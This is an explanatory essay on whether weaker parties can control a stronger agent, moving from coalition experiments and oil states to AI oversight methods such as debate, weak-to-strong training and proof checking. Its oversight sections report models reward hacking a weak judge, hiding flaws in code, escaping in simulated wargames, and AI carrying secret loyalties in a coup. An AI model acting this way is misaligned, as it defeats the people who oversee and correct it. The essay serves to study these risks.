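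Over a third of coalitions still paired a weak player with a strong one who could take everything. Some of the strong players shared voluntarily, and their partners received 26 per cent on average, compared with the 33 per cent that each weak player got when all three united. So weak players who trusted a stronger partner usually did worse than those who united, but not as badly as the theory predicts.

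This experiment is good evidence that weak agents avoid a partner who could dominate them. It is much weaker evidence about whether they can trust one another, because the rules prevented the coalition from shrinking in the way Acemoglu and colleagues describe. Two weak players had exactly two-thirds of the votes in a coalition of three, and they needed more than two-thirds to exclude the third.

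### How far ahead people look

Jandoc tested a simplified version of the model in which members could expel one another. Students at the University of Hawaii played in groups of three, with powers of 20, 35 and 45. Any two could expel the third, and the stronger of the two could then expel the weaker and take the whole prize. Players who thought this through would all stay together.

Many players did not think this through at first. In the first few games, one player took everything in more than half of the groups. Players with a power of 20 accepted about half of the offers to form a pair, even though their partner could then expel them. All three players shared the prize in about 30 per cent of the earlier games, 40 per cent of the later ones and half of the last ones. A prize of $50 in the final game, instead of $5 or $20, seemed to make players more careful, but there were too few sessions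 to be sure.

The students could learn from losing $5 and play again, but a member of a ruling council who joins the wrong purge may not get another chance. The weak may therefore need to know about this danger before they form a coalition.

Psychologists have found a simpler reason for excluding strong players. In many experiments, bargainers with the most resources are often left out of coalitions, and Wissink, van Beest and colleagues (2021), in *Strength Is Still a Weakness in Coalition Formation*, confirmed this with larger samples and real incentives. Suppose three players have resources of 4, 3 and 2, and any two of them can win. If partners share in proportion to their resources, the player with 3 gets 60 per cent by joining the one with 2, but only 43 per cent by joining the one with 4. Both weaker players get more by leaving out the strongest. Wissink, Cantiani and colleagues, in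 *Strength‐is‐weakness*, argue that this effect depends on whether people think resources give a player a legitimate claim to a larger share. If everybody thinks a strong agent doesn't deserve more, it can join a coalition for the same share as anyone else, and the weak have less reason to leave it out.

### Leaving resistance to others

A coalition whose members would never betray one another can still fail because nobody acts. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that this becomes more likely as groups grow. Suppose resisting a ruler costs one person $10 and saves the whole group $60, shared equally. In a group of four, each member saves $15, so it is worth acting alone, but in a group of twelve each saves only $5, so nobody acts. Olson added that large groups are harder to organise, and that people in a small group notice when somebody fails to help.

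Some benefits do not shrink when more people share them. If a council stops its leader from having members arrested, every member is safer, however many there are. The council's size can still matter, because each member of a larger council has more colleagues to rely on.

Suppose that any one member of a council can stop the leader but loses 5 by doing so, and that every member gains 10 if somebody stops him. Acting and waiting are equally good for a member when there is a 50 per cent chance that nobody else will act. If all the members reason in the same way and cannot agree on who should act, a council of two reaches this balance when each resists half the time, so nobody resists in 25 per cent of cases. In a council of ten, each resists only about 7 per cent of the time, and nobody resists in 46 per cent of cases. The larger council stops the leader less often even though it has five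 times as many people who could stop him.

This could explain how some leaders have escaped the control of powerful colleagues. Vladimir Putin at first faced wealthy businessmen, security chiefs and officials from Boris Yeltsin's time, and gradually neutralised them. In Indonesia, Suharto turned an army that had been his equal partner into his instrument.

Coup attempts in autocracies since 1946 give the argument some support. The data have 2,515 observations, each covering one autocracy in one year, and count attempts by insiders, successful or not, to replace the leader while keeping the regime. The army attempted fewer of these coups where the ruling party was stronger, and party officials attempted fewer where the army was stronger. The estimated chance of a military attempt fell from more than half where the party had little power to almost zero where it was very strong.

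Another result fits the idea that each group waits for the other to take the risk. Armies that rely on armoured vehicles find it harder to stage a quick coup, so party officials have less reason to wait for them. A one-standard-deviation increase in an army's use of such vehicles was associated with a 12 per cent higher likelihood of a coup attempt by party officials.

These figures measure the strength of two groups within a ruling coalition, so they are only indirect evidence about how many people it contains. A strong party might also restrain the leader well enough that the army has nothing to resist. The statistical method allows for elites who are content, but it has to infer their contentment. Powerful elites do restrain leaders on average, even if adding more of them sometimes makes each less willing to act.

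Distrust would produce much the same pattern. Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, argues that members of a regime can lose their influence over a dictator if they lack cohesion, even when he shares a lot of power. An army that expects the party to side with the leader will stay in its barracks, whether or not it also wants to leave the fighting to the party. The result for armoured vehicles fits free-riding better, but it does not rule out distrust.

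Making fewer people responsible for resisting should help a weak coalition overcome free-riding, but it would do little for two factions that each expect the other to betray them.

### Which remedies work

Olson's remedy was to reward those who contribute or penalise those who do not. American doctors, for example, joined their professional association partly because members received its journal and help with malpractice suits. In experiments, people contribute more to a common project when others can see what each has given and, in laboratory groups, when members can punish those who give nothing.

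Somebody still has to provide these rewards and penalties. In Ertürk's account, elites leave the penalties to the state, so the state, which is the strong agent, enforces the coalition that is supposed to limit it. Small groups can perhaps do without an enforcer, as foragers do when they ridicule or shun one another.

A participation threshold can make free-riding pointless. If an agreement takes effect only when everyone has joined, no one can stay out and still enjoy the benefits. In one set of experiments on paying for a common good, groups contributed significantly more on average under such a rule. The rule turns a collective action problem into a coordination problem, which is usually easier to solve. But it also gives every member a veto, so a strong agent can defeat the coalition by bribing or frightening just one member.

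Raising the threshold for expelling members is less reliable. Suppose the agents with power 3, 4 and 5 form a coalition, and a group needs more than 58 per cent of a coalition's power, instead of more than half, to expel the others. The agents with 3 and 4 together have just over 58 per cent, so they can expel the agent with 5. The agent with 4 then has only 57 per cent of the remaining power, which is too little to expel the agent with 3, so the pair lasts.

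The result is even worse for control if the agent with 10 is also present, because the three weaker agents have only 55 per cent of the total and can no longer expel the strongest. The agents with 3, 5 and 10 form a lasting coalition and expel the one with 4, so under the higher threshold the strongest agent is back in power. A threshold close to unanimity would protect every member from expulsion, including the one the others most need to restrain.

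Binding commitments have the clearest effect in the laboratory, where the experimenters enforce them at no cost to the players. In the experiments on common goods, coalitions provided less in total when members could break their commitments and had to pay for enforcement themselves than when somebody else guaranteed compliance. Weak agents facing a strong one seldom have an outside guarantor, and one would help them only if it enforced their promises to one another but not the strong agent's offers to each of them. Ke and colleagues' results suggest that a strong agent who can make binding offers will usually find a partner.

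No experiment described here combines the main dangers. A better test would vary the size of the coalition from three to fifteen or more, let members expel one another, and keep the strong player in the game after the others had united against it. It would also compare groups in which only the weak could make binding promises to one another with groups in which everyone could. If coalitions of ten shrank to seven even while a strong player remained outside, the model of Acemoglu and colleagues would apply much more directly to control.

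To study real governments, researchers would need to follow individuals instead of whole armies and parties. They could list the people who were able to stop a power grab, then use letters, minutes and later testimony to find out what each expected the others to do. This would help distinguish members who were free-riding, because they thought a colleague would act, from those who stayed at home because they thought a colleague would inform on them. A smaller council might not have made the second group any braver.

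## Whether the weak can judge what the strong do

A coalition that stays together still has to know when to act. If its members cannot tell whether the strong agent has crossed a limit, they may overlook a violation or punish the agent when it has done nothing wrong. They might judge better as a group than any of them could alone, and in 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when this is true.

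His jury theorem concerns a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote. It assumes that every member has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that the members' errors are independent. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows. If each member is more often wrong than right, adding members makes the majority less likely to be right. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the majority is right.

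| Number of judges | Each is right 60% of the time | Each is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 45 |
| 11 | 75 | 37 |
| 101 | 98 | 16 |

Secret voting does not make voters' errors independent. People who never speak to one another still make correlated errors if they rely on the same evidence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. When that evidence is misleading, each of them may also be more likely to be wrong than right.

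A strong agent can mislead all the judges in the same way, so that they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that each judge is right 60 per cent of the time when the evidence is honest and 45 per cent of the time when the agent has distorted it, and that the agent distorts it in a fifth of cases. Each judge is then right 57 per cent of the time overall. If the judges' errors were independent, a majority of 101 would be right about 92 per cent of the time, but it is right only about 81 per cent of the time. With 1,001 judges the figure drops to 80 per cent, because the majority is now wrong almost every time the agent distorts the evidence. The agent also has most reason to distort the evidence when it has broken a rule, which is when the judges most need to be right.

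AI judges have a similar weakness. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges and formed ten juries of three from the best five. The best jury was right 89.61 per cent of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more often than the best single judge, because the top models made most of their mistakes on the same questions.

Adding judges therefore can't replace helping each one judge better. AI researchers call this problem scalable oversight, and most of their methods are meant to make the strong agent's work easier to check.

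### Why checking can be easier than doing

People can often recognise a correct answer they could not have found. Someone who cannot solve a sudoku can still check a finished grid by looking for repeated numbers in each row, column and box. The solver has to search through many possible grids, while the checker looks at only one.

Checking research can also take less time than doing it. In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set AI agents to work on an open research problem in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The researchers spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to find those solutions themselves. They expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results, because the agents may then produce ideas that people find hard to verify.

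Checking is much harder when the checker has to show that something is absent. A reviewer can prove that a program is dangerous by pointing to one harmful line, but has to account for all of a program's million lines to be sure that none is harmful. This is a problem for control, which often depends on knowing that an agent has not done something.

Oversight methods therefore tend to need tasks with a helpful structure. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives as examples tasks that divide into simpler parts and tasks whose answers are easier to evaluate than to produce.

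### Splitting a task into parts

In 2018 Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a method called iterated amplification, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes as combining answers to easier subquestions into a training signal for a hard question. In outline, it works like this:

1. A person divides a hard question into easier ones.
2. AI assistants answer the easier questions, and the person can check their answers.
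3. The person combines these into an answer to the hard question.
4. Developers train an AI to give such answers directly.
5. The person uses the improved AI as an assistant on still harder questions.

Recursive reward modelling, a related proposal from the same year, applies this idea to feedback. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), models that have learned to predict people's preferences give feedback to other models, and successively better preference models help train increasingly capable AIs.

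Both methods can accumulate errors. If a task has 100 parts and a person judges each one correctly 99 per cent of the time, the chance of judging them all correctly is about 37 per cent. Parts that look harmless separately can also be harmful together, and AIs that each work on one part may not notice, as in Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis experiment. Somebody still has to judge how the parts fit together, which may be harder than judging any single part.

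### Debate between two AIs

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed another method in 2018. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposing answers to a question, and a weaker judge, a person or another AI, decides which is right. Developers can train the AIs to win. The judge does not have to solve the problem, and each AI has a reason to expose its opponent's mistakes. The method assumes that a lie is harder to defend than to refute and that the AIs do not collude.

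A judge may need to check very little to settle a disagreement between two AIs. Suppose they start from the same numbers but disagree about the result of a calculation with 1,024 steps. The judge asks both for their value after step 512. If the values match, there is an error in the second half of the calculation, and otherwise there is one in the first half. Ten such questions narrow the disagreement to a single step, which the judge can check by hand. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies the general question mathematically and concludes that a judge may need to inspect very little of a debate, even on complex tasks. However, arguments about policy or medicine can rarely be divided this cleanly.

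Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested the method on 507 people. The questions covered ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as mirror life. About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. In most of the experiments, each participant chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Other participants questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, whether or not it was true. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

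| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1 | 62.5 |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 |

The improvement raises individual judges' accuracy from below one half to above it, so it makes a much larger difference to a majority vote. By Condorcet's theorem, if 101 people judged independently and each was right 41.3 per cent of the time, the majority would be right in about 4 per cent of cases. If each was right 57.6 per cent of the time, the majority would be right in about 94 per cent. Real groups would gain less, because people who have read the same debate are likely to share some of its errors.

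Discussing the debate afterwards did not make people more accurate, but their more confident judgments were more often right. Judgments held with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all judgments. Only about 28 per cent of judgments were that confident, so overseers who relied on them alone would leave most questions undecided.

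AI judges gained less from debate than people did. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48 per cent. Enlarging AI panels from three judges to seven brought no significant improvement. When all the judges on a panel were copies of one model, those in the minority often gave way to the majority, and more often when they were right than when they were wrong. When the judges were different models, those in the minority gave way more often when they were wrong, and discussion among seven such judges raised their accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent. This supports Drexler's preference for varied systems over many copies of one.

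People can also be swayed by how an argument is presented. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) studied 369 human judges and found that certain styles of presentation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not that side was right.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigates why debate works in some experiments and not in others. One AI proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and another AI, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. With three of five pairs of models, the judge did better than when it heard only from the proposer, mainly because it accepted fewer wrong solutions. With the other two pairs, the critic made no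 difference.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was hardly better than the judge, and the judge tended to treat the objections as evidence in themselves. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the finding suggests a test developers could run before relying on a critic. Long exchanges may be unnecessary for tasks like these, because one critique provided almost all the benefit.

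These experiments used AIs that nobody had trained to win debates. Training could make them more honest, or just better at winning. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied this at Google DeepMind with mathematics problems. They trained a model to produce solutions that a weaker model would judge correct. The judge did not have the right answers, but the researchers did, so they could tell when the judge was wrong.

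Without a critic, the model soon learned to win the judge's approval with wrong answers. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then declined, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. When the same model also learned to criticise solutions, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed high. Training on the right answers gave 77.3 per cent, so the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training without a critic and training on the right answers. The judge, which could solve only about 67 per cent of the problems itself, had helped to train a model more accurate than itself.

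The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because on a task where nobody knows the right answers, developers could not see the accuracy falling and would not know when to stop training. A weaker judge was less reliable, but adding a round in which the model replied to its critic made up for much of the loss.

The critic also needed limits, because it soon won almost every debate when it could write as much as it liked. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but a critic might need more space to explain a subtle mistake. They think debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some way.

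### Training a strong model on a weak one's labels

Burns and colleagues tried a method in which the overseer does not need to judge every answer correctly. They hoped that a strong model already knew how to do a task and needed only rough guidance about which task people wanted. Their experiments at OpenAI had four steps:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers, to serve as a weak supervisor.
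2. The supervisor labelled new examples, making some mistakes.
3. They trained a much stronger model on these labels.
4. They trained another copy of the stronger model on correct answers, to see how well it could do.

They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered. For example, if the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time and the strong model could reach 80, a model that reaches 70 after training on the supervisor's labels has recovered half of the gap.

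On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was roughly as capable as GPT-2, a much older model. It recovered nearly 80 per cent when the training also rewarded it for confidence in its own answers. But models recovered only about 10 per cent when predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer. This is a serious weakness because developers use such predictions to train AI to behave as people want.

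Strong models also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, especially when the gap between them was large and training went on too long. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, finding that the weak teacher must itself perform well on new examples and that the strong model must not train too long on the teacher's labels. Burns and colleagues warn that future AIs may imitate human errors more easily than the models in their experiments imitated a smaller model's errors.

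Wen and colleagues returned to this problem in 2026 with smaller models and a similar task of predicting preferences. Two of them spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and the best recovered 23 per cent of the gap. Nine AI agents working in parallel then found a method that recovered 97 per cent in five days, for about $18,000. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's full-scale training system, they saw no clear improvement.

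The agents could submit their predictions and learn how much of the gap they had recovered, but calculating that score requires the correct answers. Overseers of an AI that had surpassed all human experts would have no such score. If the AI disagreed with their labels, they could not easily tell which was wrong. They would be relying on the goals it had learned, so this method is more a way to align an AI than to control it.

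### How oversight changes as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight depends on the capability gap. They had language models of different abilities play four games in which one side tried to defeat oversight and the other tried to uphold it. They rated the models' general ability with Elo scores, which are also used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9 per cent of the points.

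From the results they estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a model 400 points above it in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two AIs is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the secret killer in a party game | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a flaw that an AI has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

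Debate had a far higher success rate than the other three games, but a judge would be right half the time by guessing, while a player acting at random would almost never win the others. Success generally became less likely in all four games as the gap grew, levelling off near 50 per cent in debate.

These estimates already include help from AIs of intermediate ability. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. Each step is easier than crossing the whole gap at once, but every step has to succeed. If each of five steps works 90 per cent of the time, all five succeed only about 59 per cent of the time. Engels and colleagues found that extra steps help most when greater ability improves overseers more than it improves the models they oversee.

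On three of the four sets of questions tested in debate, more capable models were better judges, while more capable debaters were no better at winning over a given judge. But in Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the side hiding the flaw more than it helped the other side.

The models date from 2025 or earlier and were playing roles that researchers had given them. The percentages come from lines fitted to their results and are not forecasts for present systems. They are better evidence that the kind of task affects how well oversight works, and that an overseer who can manage a slightly stronger system may fail with a much stronger one.

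### Whether people can resist a persuasive AI

Overseers who read an AI's explanations may also come to believe things because the AI argues well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. People rated their agreement with a political or social policy from 0 to 100, talked with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

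The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. On average, their conversations moved opinions 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and the AI's conversations moved them 4.6 points more than that. Having the same AI coach the debaters did not close the gap.

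The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it could say. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When it had to write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than they were. Listeners were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether listeners thought it had lied or made things up.

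In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, professional fundraisers raised donations by about 7 pence per person and the AI raised them by about 21 pence.

Policy opinions don't have correct answers the way mathematics problems do, so these results don't measure how often an AI could make an overseer accept something false. But if true and false claims persuade people about equally, an AI's ability to convince them is poor evidence that it is right. This could also make Rost's checks fail together even if they seem unrelated, since a legislature, an auditor and a court may all be reading the same AI's explanations.

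The people in these experiments heard only one side, like those with a single adviser in Carro and colleagues' study. An opposing AI could point out false claims, though the judge would then have twice as many claims to consider. Limiting how much an AI can write may also help, since length limits removed the AI's advantage over human debaters and kept Kenton and colleagues' critics from dominating their judge. The AI's influence also faded with time, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months among the people the researchers could reach again, but overseers can seldom wait that long.

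### Proofs that a machine can check

For some tasks, the weak can check a strong agent's work without relying on its arguments. An AI can write a mathematical proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker can then test whether every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The checker does not need to be intelligent, and it cannot be persuaded. People do not have to understand the proof, but they do have to trust the checker and make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant.

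A weak checker can verify work far beyond its own ability. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), AI systems went from formal proofs at the level of mathematical olympiads in 2025 to research-level proofs in number theory and fluid dynamics in 2026.

This works only where people can state exactly what would count as success. The table compares several tasks.

| Task | What a simple check can settle | What people still have to judge |
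|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Whether each step follows | Whether the formal statement says what they meant |
| Writing a program with a proof that it meets a specification | Whether the proof is valid | Whether the specification leaves out a possible harm |
| Making a school timetable | Whether any class or teacher is in two places at once | Whether the timetable suits the pupils |
| Summarising a long document | Whether the quotations are accurate | Whether the summary leaves out something important |
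| Planning research | Whether the calculations are right | Whether the research is worth doing |

Kenton and colleagues expect oversight to be needed most for tasks like the last two and for difficult value judgments. Their method has so far worked only on mathematics, and they think an AI judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones when no answer is clearly correct. Elasky and colleagues also leave open whether their results apply to tasks that a program cannot check.

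The weak may still be able to choose limits they can check. A cap on an AI's electricity use needs a reliable meter, whereas a rule against harming people's interests needs somebody to decide what those interests are. Clear limits also make it easier for people to act together, as Hadfield and Weingast argue. But such limits cover only part of what people care about, and an AI could stay within its electricity cap and still give its overseers bad advice.

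## Whether the strong will go on needing the weak

Weak agents who stay together and judge well still need some way to enforce a limit. Myerson's captains could refuse to fight, and the crowds in mass campaigns could refuse to work. Such refusals hurt the strong only while the strong need what the weak withhold. No state has ever been able to run with only a handful of people, so nobody can directly observe what would happen if one could. The nearest historical cases are states that live on oil revenue.

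### Rulers who live on oil

A government funded by taxes has to collect money from many people, who can hide their income or ask for something in return. A government that owns oil wells can sell the oil abroad and needs only the people who run the wells. Political scientists call this kind of government a rentier state. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, trace the idea to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy, who observed that such governments could bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents without taxing their citizens.

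Suppose a ruler has an income of 100 a year, and his subjects threaten to stop paying taxes unless he accepts an elected parliament. A parliament would cost him 30 a year.

| Income from taxes | Income from oil | Keeps if he accepts | Keeps if he refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 70 | 10 |
| 40 | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| 25 | 75 | 70 | 75 |

He accepts as long as taxes bring in more than 30. So as oil replaces taxes, his subjects' leverage can shrink for years with no visible effect, and then a small further change can end it.

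Political scientists have looked for this effect across many countries. Ross (2015) reports in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* that autocracies with and without oil were equally likely to become democratic between 1960 and 1979, but that after 1979 those without oil were almost three times as likely to do so as those with it. No country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. A meta-analysis of 29 studies also found that oil made democracy less likely.

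The timing supports the idea that rulers' dependence on taxes matters. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries, so the oil did not free rulers from needing taxes. Governments then took over the industry, and the money began to go to rulers.

One of the few field experiments on the subject tested the behaviour of citizens, using 1,863 villagers in Indonesia's Blora district. A treatment built around taxation led villagers to monitor their officials more, while one built around a windfall did not.

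### Whether oil is to blame

A country might have both oil and an autocrat because of some earlier cause. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) tried to rule this out by comparing each country with its own past, using records from as early as 1800. They found no sign that oil or other resources held back democracy. They also examined 53 countries that relied heavily on resources, most of which had become more democratic over time, and concluded that resources had helped democracy or made no difference to it in 45 of them.

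In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and pointed out that no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, so most of the long record contains little information about oil. Between 1940 and 1980, countries above and below that threshold became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries below it became democratic more than twice as often as those above it, and five times as often when the threshold was $500.

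They also objected that the 53 countries had no comparison group. If oil states gain two points on a democracy scale while other states gain five, someone who looks only at the oil states will see progress and may conclude that oil did no harm.

This reply is convincing about the period since 1980, but it does not settle where the effect occurs. Smith and Waldner think the evidence for a curse comes overwhelmingly from the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, while oil producers in Latin America became democratic. They argue that the small Gulf states distort the comparison because they might never have survived as separate countries without oil, so there are few similar states without oil to compare them with. When they correct for this, they find no general curse. According to Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels*, Guyana, which recently discovered a great deal of oil, has not changed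 as the theory predicts either.

The evidence best supports the narrower claim that oil money has helped existing autocrats stay in power, at least in some regions since about 1980. Results for democracies are mixed. Some studies Ross reviews suggest that oil stabilizes rich democracies with strong institutions and weakens poorer ones. It may therefore matter whether a country has working elections and courts before the oil money arrives, because people can use them to claim a share of it.

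Oil also removes only part of a ruler's dependence on his people. He still needs soldiers and oil workers, and strikes by Iran's oil workers in 1978 helped bring down the Shah. A ruler with machines for both jobs would be safer than the Shah was, so the record of oil states may understate how much AI could reduce rulers' need for their people.

### Votes for soldiers and lenders

If being needed gives people power, rulers should share more power when they need people more. In 1918, after almost four years of war, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21. Men who had served could vote from 19, while many conscientious objectors lost the vote for five years. These terms look like payment for service, but the same law gave the vote only to women over 30, which excluded many of the women who had made the army's shells.

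Rulers may also go back on their promises once the need has passed. In May 1815, with Napoleon back in power, King Frederick William III of Prussia promised his subjects a national assembly. Napoleon lost at Waterloo a few weeks later, and the king never called one. But a law of 1820 required an assembly's consent for new state debt. The government avoided this for years by borrowing through a state-owned company. In 1847 the next king wanted a large loan for a railway and had to call an assembly. It refused the loan because he would not promise to let it meet regularly.

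These cases are selected, and there are counterexamples. Russia's tsars conscripted serfs for generations without giving them a vote. The weak gain leverage from being needed only if they can refuse together.

A right may also outlast the need that helped create it. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting young men for the Vietnam War. The draft ended two years later, but 18-year-olds kept the vote.

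### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could end people's leverage even if no AI disobeyed its owner. They think economies and states have served people tolerably well largely because neither could run without human work and thought. If machines become better and cheaper at nearly everything, competition will push companies and governments to replace people, and those that hold back will lose to their rivals.

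The effect of the strong's reliance on the weak has been called implicit alignment, but it is closer to control. A baker who needs customers has to please them whether or not he cares about them.

Consumers lose influence over companies first through falling wages. American consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in their economy, so companies mostly make what people want. But most people need wages to spend. If their wages shrink, companies will do better by serving whoever has money, which may increasingly mean other companies that run on AI.

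People could become richer and still lose influence in this way. Suppose households and AI-run companies each spend 50 a year, and household spending grows by 3 per cent a year while the companies' spending grows by 20. After ten years, households spend about 67, but their share of all spending falls from 50 to 18 per cent. If the price of land rises as fast as total spending, households can afford only about a third as much land as before. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, where people live well but no longer steer the economy, from absolute disempowerment, where they struggle to afford necessities.

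The state's need for citizens could decline at the same time. A government that taxes the profits of AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or keep them content, much like a government funded by oil. It might still hold elections, but politicians would rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them, and the laws could be too complicated for voters to judge. If the government ignored the voters, it would have less to fear from strikes, and its surveillance systems might detect a protest before it grew.

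Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to culture. An ideology that ruined its believers used to die out with them. If AIs can write, spread and act on ideas, a harmful ideology might no longer need healthy human followers.

People normally expect to use one kind of influence to restore another, for example by voting for rules that restrain companies. But companies can also spend money to change the rules in ways that earn them more. Even when people succeed in restoring one kind of influence, they can lose another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy things again, but they depend on a state that no longer depends on them.

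### What the labour share can measure

Economists already track the share of income that goes to workers. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2025 that this share had stayed near 60 per cent in the United States for over a century. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put workers' share of nonfarm business output at 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. A different measure, which covers the whole economy, shows pay and benefits falling to 49.6 per cent of income in the same quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

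Most of this decline happened before AI could do much work. The business measure stood at 66.2 per cent in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010, according to Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. The Federal Reserve official Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). McGeever, in *Can productivity boom lift US workers' record low share of GDP?*, attributes the decline to weaker bargaining power, technology and globalisation. The economist Gregory Daco, cited by Roytburg (2026) in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, thinks that even the recent gains in productivity predate AI.

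Workers' leverage depends on what would stop if they stayed at home. The engineers who keep a power grid running, for example, receive a tiny part of national income but could shut down most of the economy. The earnings figures suggest that workers have been losing bargaining power for some time, but they don't measure this leverage.

Rising wages could also give people a false sense of security. Kulveit and colleagues describe a simple model in which wages rise as machines take over more tasks, then collapse before machines can do all of them. Wages might rise at first partly because cheap machine work makes the remaining human work more valuable.

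A better test would be how long a tax office, an army or a power company could operate without most of its staff. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest measuring how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. If the leverage can disappear suddenly, as in the oil ruler example, these measures would be most useful before anything has visibly gone wrong.

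### Coups that need few people

Gradual disempowerment might take decades and have no culprit. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider a faster danger, in which a small group or even one person uses AI to seize control of a state. Coups have always needed many helpers, any of whom might refuse or warn somebody.

Suppose a coup succeeds only if ten commanders all obey, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of obeying. The chance that all ten obey is about 11 per cent. If machines that always obey replace seven of them, the chance rises to 51 per cent. If machines replace all ten, it rises to 100 per cent, because no commander is left who could refuse.

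A head of state could openly order that military AI obey only him. An AI developer could instead build a secret loyalty into systems that the army or the civil service later adopts. If those systems help design their successors, they might pass the loyalty on. Davidson and colleagues also worry about a few people having sole access to the most capable AI, which could do the work of a huge staff of planners, hackers and weapons designers for them.

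A reader's comment on *AI-enabled coups* points out that anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust the AI to take power and then hand it to him, at a time when he can't easily use people to keep the AI in check. He may end up installing the AI as ruler. This risk should discourage a careful plotter, but it may not stop one who is overconfident or who expects a rival to act first.

### Whether votes, property or loyal AI could be enough

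If AI does what its users want, people might not need their old leverage. An AI that served an ordinary citizen faithfully could explain a complicated law to her, warn her about manipulation and negotiate for her with companies. It could also help millions of people find out who else would join a boycott, which would ease the coordination problem. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose such AI delegates.

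But good advice does not remove a collective action problem. An honest AI could tell a manager that everybody will lose influence if all companies replace their staff, and also that his own company will fail if it is the only one that doesn't. Both statements might be true, and he would probably replace his staff. A citizen's AI also has to be nearly as capable as the AI that companies and officials use against her, and they can usually pay for more computing power. Loyal AI would help people most if they still had something they could withhold from the companies and officials.

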